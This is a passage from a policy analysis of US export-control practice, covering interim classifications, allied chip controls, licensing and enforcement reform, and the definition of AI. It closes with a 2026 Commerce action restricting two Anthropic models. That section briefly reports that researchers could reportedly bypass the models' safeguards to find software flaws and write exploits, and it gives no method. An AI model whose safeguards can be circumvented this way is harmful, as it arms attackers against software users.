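BIS had a tool for closing such gaps, a temporary classification it created in 2012 and numbered 0Y521. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the type of item, such as D for software or E for technology. Exporters need a licence to send items in this classification to almost any destination. This gives BIS time to seek agreement from other countries, find a permanent entry for the item or decide that it doesn't need controlling. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or reclassifies the item.

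BIS used this tool in January 2020, during the same ten months, for AI software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery. The control took effect on the day BIS published it and covered every country except Canada. BIS could probably have protected at least some of the six Wassenaar technologies the same way. Cinelli didn't recommend using the classification more.

With chipmaking equipment, by contrast, BIS acted before U.S. allies did. Japan and the Netherlands make some of the most important machines for producing advanced chips. American officials had discussed the October 2022 rule with both governments, but Cinelli said they were at a different stage in developing their own policies. BIS went ahead with mostly unilateral controls.

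In her written statement, Cinelli says that Japan and the Netherlands followed in "mid-2024". This must be a slip, because she testified in May 2024 and described their measures as coming before the October 2023 rule. Wolf dated them to the summer of 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch controls in September.

Harrell cited trade data suggesting that Chinese chipmakers used the delay to speed up their equipment purchases in the months before the Japanese and Dutch controls began. He expected this to weaken the controls until the companies had used up their stockpiles, and recommended leaving as little time as possible between announcing a control and applying it. That is hard to combine with the longer consultation that would have answered Cinelli's complaints, since publishing a draft also gives Chinese buyers advance notice.

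But waiting might have been worse. Harrell argued that allies sometimes won't act until the United States does, and the timing fits his view, since both countries acted within a year of the American rule. Waiting for a Wassenaar agreement would have been hopeless because the group decides by consensus and Russia, a member, had started blocking new controls. Wolf added that many allies had no legal power to impose some of the controls Washington wanted.

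Allies also doubted Washington's motives. Wolf said that people at conferences abroad asked him what a memory chip had to do with a nuclear weapon, and that most suspected the controls were meant to help American companies. Cinelli agreed that persuading allies was difficult. She told the commissioners that American "powers of persuasion right now are not so great", and that allies might see the threat differently because they hadn't seen the same intelligence. She suggested sharing more of it.

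By the spring of 2024 Britain, France, Spain and Japan had each announced controls outside Wassenaar on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Wolf thought the group would probably have adopted these controls without the vetoes. In September 2024 BIS introduced similar controls and let exporters ship many of the items without a licence to countries that had matched them. This gave other governments a reason to join without making Washington wait for all of them.

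Cinelli complained in 2021 that the government had left technology uncontrolled while it finished its paperwork, and in 2024 that it had controlled technology with rules that weren't ready. These complaints are compatible. An interim control could address both problems if BIS imposed it quickly, limited it to items it could describe precisely, and replaced it once allies had agreed on something permanent. This is an inference from her two testimonies, as Cinelli never proposed it as a general policy. It fits her advice at the 2024 hearing that officials who want to define a technology by performance thresholds should do so.

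Nvidia's A800 shows the main weakness of this approach. A precise threshold lets exporters know what they may sell, but it also lets chip designers know exactly how to stay below it. Officials wanted the October 2022 rule to slow a whole industry in China, not just keep out a few products, so they also restricted ordinary supplies and the work of American engineers. A narrow interim control suits a single new technology, such as the image-analysis software of 2020, better than an aim that broad.

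## What would she change in licensing and enforcement, and what has she said about AI?

Cinelli's main complaint about licensing and enforcement was that companies lack information they need to obey the rules. Most of the changes she proposed to Congress in 2024 would have made the government tell companies more, both before they ship an item and after officials refuse a licence. She said much less about AI, and her clearest point was that the government had no agreed definition of it.

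### Enforcement and missing information

In her 2024 statement, Cinelli attributed the two errors that BIS cites most often, misclassifying an item and missing a sanctioned party, largely to gaps in the information available to companies. Few EAR99 classifications are public, so an exporter often can't check its own decision against an official one. As evidence, she pointed to the number of civil cases over 15 years in which companies sent EAR99 items to sanctioned parties. Those cases are better evidence that buyers are hard to identify than that items are hard to classify, since an exporter can classify an item correctly and still sell it to a sanctioned party.

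Her argument about buyers is stronger. Ownership records may be unavailable in the buyer's country, and she told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that data from China had in some cases stopped altogether. The US government sometimes knows a company is a risk but doesn't publish this, to protect its intelligence gathering. The exporter may then have no way to discover the problem before shipping.

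She gave the example of the Department of Energy, which companies in the battery supply chain had asked for a list of the foreign officials they needed to watch for. In May 2024 the department declined because the list would change often and miss people, and because it lacked the resources to do this for every company. Cinelli observed that industry has the same limits. BIS had been more helpful in December 2020, when it published the names of foreign "military end users" so that all exporters would learn them at the same time.

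Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS, explained his priorities in a series of policy memos. In one from April 2023, he wrote that industry and universities "must have proper compliance systems in place". He encouraged companies to report violations by others and warned that BIS would treat a failure to disclose a violation as an aggravating factor. A January 2024 memo covered a two-track system for voluntary disclosures, which separates technical slips from serious violations.

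Cinelli gave Axelrod credit for telling companies and allied governments what he expected. But she noted in a footnote that neither ECRA nor the EAR requires anyone to have a compliance programme. The Bank Secrecy Act does require banks to have one. BIS had previously let each exporter decide how to manage its risk, so the word "must" seemed inconsistent to her.

In practice the difference may be small for a large exporter, because BIS can impose civil penalties even for innocent mistakes and already considers a company's compliance programme when it sets them. It matters more to a small firm or a university laboratory that reads the memo as law. In September 2024 BIS put part of the policy into its regulations, including the rule that deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against a company. That made the penalty policy more formal but didn't create a duty to have a compliance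 programme.

The footnote continues an argument Cinelli made in 2021 using the "desk drawer" case, *Pulungan v. United States*. Doli Pulungan had tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The State Department had decided that the scopes were military equipment but had not published the decision, and the appeals court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew he needed a licence. Axelrod's memos were public, so they were a much milder problem. In both cases, Cinelli was concerned that officials were holding people to a standard that was not in the published rules. She also regretted that President Biden had revoked two 2019 orders limiting how far agencies could make policy through informal guidance.

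### One control list and one party list

Cinelli asked Congress to authorise a single control list that would combine the Commerce Control List, the Munitions List, the nuclear regulations and other lists. Every agency would use the same technical thresholds. At the hearing she said a company shouldn't need "an engineer, a lawyer, and an economist" to work out which controls apply.

The Obama administration had already tried to create a single list. It moved many items from the State Department's list to Commerce's and rewrote entries on both to fit together better, but it never merged the lists. The main obstacle is that each list carries different legal consequences. For example, Congress reviews large arms sales, US law generally bars arms exports to China, and many nuclear exports need an agreement between governments.

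A combined list could keep those differences by stating which law applies to each entry. This would help a company that doesn't know whether to ask State or Commerce, but not an engineer who miscalculates a chip's performance. Agencies would also have to agree on definitions, which fits poorly with her 2021 defence of an open-ended "national security". She could reasonably want both common technical terms and flexible policy, but she didn't explain what should be commonly defined and what should be left flexible.

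Her second proposal was a single list of sanctioned parties. She told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that she didn't mean the combined lists already available on government websites and in commercial software, because each list in them still names parties for its own purposes.

But those purposes are the best reason to keep the lists separate. A company on the Unverified List may be there only because BIS couldn't check it, while the Treasury can freeze the assets of a party on its main sanctions list. If Congress created a single list and treated every name the same, it would be too harsh on the first or too lenient on the second. If it kept a different treatment for each name, the list would look much like the combined lists that Cinelli found inadequate.

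A single list would also miss companies that are sanctioned without being named. Under the Treasury's "fifty percent rule", a company is sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it, so an exporter has to know who owns the buyer. Cinelli wanted the government to share what it knows about subsidiaries, affiliates and companies with little public information. This proposal would do more than a merged list to prevent the errors she described.

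Publishing a company's name can reveal how officials learned of it, or prompt the owners to set up a new company. To reduce these risks, BIS sometimes writes privately to the exporters most likely to receive an order. But other sellers don't get the warning, and the buyer may turn to one of them.

### Faster decisions and better reasons

Cinelli also wanted faster licensing and better explanations of individual decisions. She said officials too often cited vague "national security" or "foreign policy" grounds, which didn't help a company avoid the same problem next time. BIS's regulations require it to tell an applicant why it intends to deny a licence, but let it leave out details when national security or foreign policy requires, so her complaint is about how often officials use that exception.

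Officials have good reason to use it in some cases. If BIS explains that it denied a licence because of a particular shareholder or delivery address, the applicant may tell the buyer, who can change it and try again through another seller. BIS could instead tell the applicant whether the problem was the item, the buyer or the intended use, without revealing the evidence. Cinelli didn't say how much detail she wanted.

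Kevin Wolf offered another approach in his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He thought people who disliked licensing decisions should look first at the policies in the regulations, which tell reviewers when to approve or deny an application. But he pointed out that the regulations don't define their standards, such as a presumption of denial. In his view, that presumption should require the applicant and any agencies supporting it to show that the buyer and the use are acceptable, and a presumption of approval should require the government to explain a refusal. BIS could publish such definitions without disclosing anything about a particular buyer.

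According to Wolf's figures, BIS processed 41,446 licence applications in fiscal year 2021, and 568 of them, about 1.4%, went to a senior committee because agencies disagreed. Formal disputes between agencies therefore can't explain most delays. More staff might speed up licensing more than a new procedure would, though Cinelli gave no figures on waiting times that would show where the delays occur.

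### What she would borrow from AUKUS

Cinelli's model for these reforms was AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Congress had passed legislation to make it easier for the three countries to share military technology, and Cinelli wanted it to take a similar lead on the EAR, with simpler licensing, accurate classification, reliable partners and secure supply chains. She told the commissioners that she had "great hope" for AUKUS, provided the partners met its conditions before sharing any technology.

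As an example of the bargain, Wolf said the United States had removed most dual-use controls on exports to Australia and Britain, which in return were making their export control systems comparable to the American one. He suggested offering other close allies similar treatment if they adopted the new controls on China and could enforce them.

AUKUS is limited as a model because it eases trade between three governments that already share intelligence and trust each other's enforcement. Most of Cinelli's complaints were about sales to China or to buyers whose owners are hard to trace. An AUKUS-style arrangement could free officials to spend more time on those cases, but it wouldn't help an exporter find out who owns a company in Shenzhen. AUKUS also still uses lists. When the State Department created its licensing exemption in August 2024, it limited the exemption to approved users and excluded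 some technologies.

### Loper Bright and the courts

Cinelli warned the Commission that a pending Supreme Court case, *Loper Bright*, could constrain BIS. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If the Court limited that doctrine, she said, BIS would need clearer instructions from Congress.

On June 28, 2024, five weeks after the hearing, the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may find an agency's reading persuasive, and Congress can still give an agency discretion. The ruling was at least as strong as Cinelli had expected, but its effect on BIS is limited. The Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge regulations in court, and ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from that act.

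Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, but the second kind of claim is very hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that wanted to get off the Entity List, and said only an extreme error by the agency would be enough. The end of *Chevron* changes little here, because a court applying that test doesn't simply choose the best reading of the law.

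*Loper Bright* matters more when the government takes someone to court, because a judge in a criminal case must decide what the law prohibits. Cinelli's advice that Congress should write clearer laws was sound, but the ruling put less pressure on BIS to ask for them than she suggested. The exemption also weakens the accountability she called for in 2021, because a company that gets a vague explanation has little chance of getting a judge to review it.

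### A definition of AI

Cinelli used the example of AI to show why a single control list would need common definitions. She wrote in May 2024 that there was "no one definition of AI", and that Congress, several departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office each had their own. In her oral statement, she counted at least 15 definitions. She said that without common definitions to decide what export controls should apply to, "we begin on a foundation of sand".

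Congress wrote a general definition of AI in 2020, and President Biden used it in his October 2023 order on AI. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That includes a film recommendation service as well as the most advanced language model. Even if every government department adopted this definition, it would not help an exporter decide whether a product needs a licence.

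Export controls usually avoid having to define AI by describing something narrower. The chip rules, for example, need no definition of AI. Cinelli's own advice to define technology by performance thresholds where possible is more useful here than a common definition of the whole field.

In her written testimony, she took no position on controlling model weights. The government first tried to control them in January 2025, eight months after she last testified.

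### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of some advanced closed models, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. A model is closed if its developer doesn't publish the weights. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, and developers can estimate a model's total from their own records. Exporting the weights required a licence for every destination, although ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that a group of lower-risk countries would receive much easier treatment.

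The rule was close to what Cinelli had asked for in one respect, because BIS had published a technical definition that companies could apply. The Trump administration still abandoned it in May 2025, and officials said it would have "stifled American innovation". A common definition can't settle a disagreement over whether the government should control something at all. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* reports that BIS promised a replacement.

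The threshold also had a technical weakness, because training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do and doesn't show whether users can get around the model's safeguards. The ability to get around safeguards was the problem that led the Commerce Department to act in June 2026.

### The action against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice,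 so it shut off both models for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first was a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from all countries. The second was section 1758 of ECRA, which allows interim controls through such letters, but for technologies that the government has already identified through its public process. There is no sign that it had identified advanced AI models this way.

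It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, gave the best argument for the government. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify as technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

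A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Three days later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

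An agreed definition of "export" would have mattered much more than a shared definition of AI. The letter named the two models and nobody doubted they were AI, so defining AI would have changed almost nothing. If BIS had said publicly that remote access to a model could be an export, Anthropic could have prepared to screen foreign users, and its lawyers could have challenged that reading before an emergency. If BIS had confirmed its older advice, Commerce would have needed a different legal power.

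Other developers needed to know which abilities would lead to restrictions. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, Commerce should have applied them to many more models from other companies. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worried it and publish a control under 0Y521, the temporary classification Cinelli had discussed in 2021. This would have given every developer the same test, though officials would first have needed a reliable way to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

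*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that Commerce could have ended much of the speculation by describing the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models were likely to face similar restrictions.

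Commerce could have done this without publishing instructions for bypassing the safeguards, which would have been dangerous while the flaw remained. But an explanation alone would not have kept the models online. Anthropic shut them off because the order covered every foreign user and took effect before it could separate those users from Americans. A narrower order or a few days' notice would have helped Anthropic's customers more.

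The government's policy for later models is still mostly secret. An executive order of June 2, 2026 had set up a voluntary process for officials to examine advanced models before release, and said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and waited for approval before releasing it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can no longer treat the process as voluntary. It calls on Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model.

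The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The law firm Paul, Weiss had warned that the benchmarks for deciding this might remain classified. Classified benchmarks would resemble the secret designation in *Pulungan*, although officials can tell a developer privately that its model is covered. Publishing the exact tests might help developers train models to pass them, but officials could publish the kinds of ability they test for and explain how a company can contest the result.
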